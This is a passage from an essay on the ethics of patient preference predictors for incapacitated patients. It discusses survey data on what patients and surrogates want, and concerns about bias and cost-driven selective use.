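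If even that estimate wronged him, the doctors would still have to decide about the tube. They would need to compare that wrong with the harm of giving a dying man weeks of treatment he would have refused, or of withholding treatment he would have wanted. Basu's view could make them more reluctant to use the patient's race, but it would not by itself show that they should ignore it.

### What patients and surrogates want

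In a large survey of patients, nearly 80% wanted doctors to use a predictor if it made surrogates' predictions more accurate. Most of them wanted to leave the family in charge. Of all respondents, 54% wanted their family to receive the prediction, 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and 7% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected. Another 15% did not want anyone to use a predictor for them.

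These answers suggest that many people care more about getting the right treatment than about how others work out what it is. But their support depends on an improvement in accuracy that researchers have not yet shown in real decisions. The 2007 indicator was only as accurate as surrogates, and the Swiss models did better than partners at predicting survey answers.

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. Twenty-one supported using a predictor, on the same condition of greater accuracy. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Unlike patients, the surrogates thought that they should decide whether and how to use a predictor, even if the patient had wanted something else.

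Some surrogates feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny patients expensive care or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups. More than half of those interviewed were African American. These fears are reasonable even if a predictor is accurate on average, because a hospital that saves money when patients refuse treatment has a motive to consult it selectively. Requiring doctors to consult it for every patient in a given situation or for none would reduce that temptation.

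When a patient never gave his views on predictors, a doctor who consults one because most patients approve is again inferring one person's preference from a group's. By the survey's figures, about one patient in seven would object. Hospitals could avoid this guess for many patients by asking their views on predictors at admission, when staff already ask for a next of kin.
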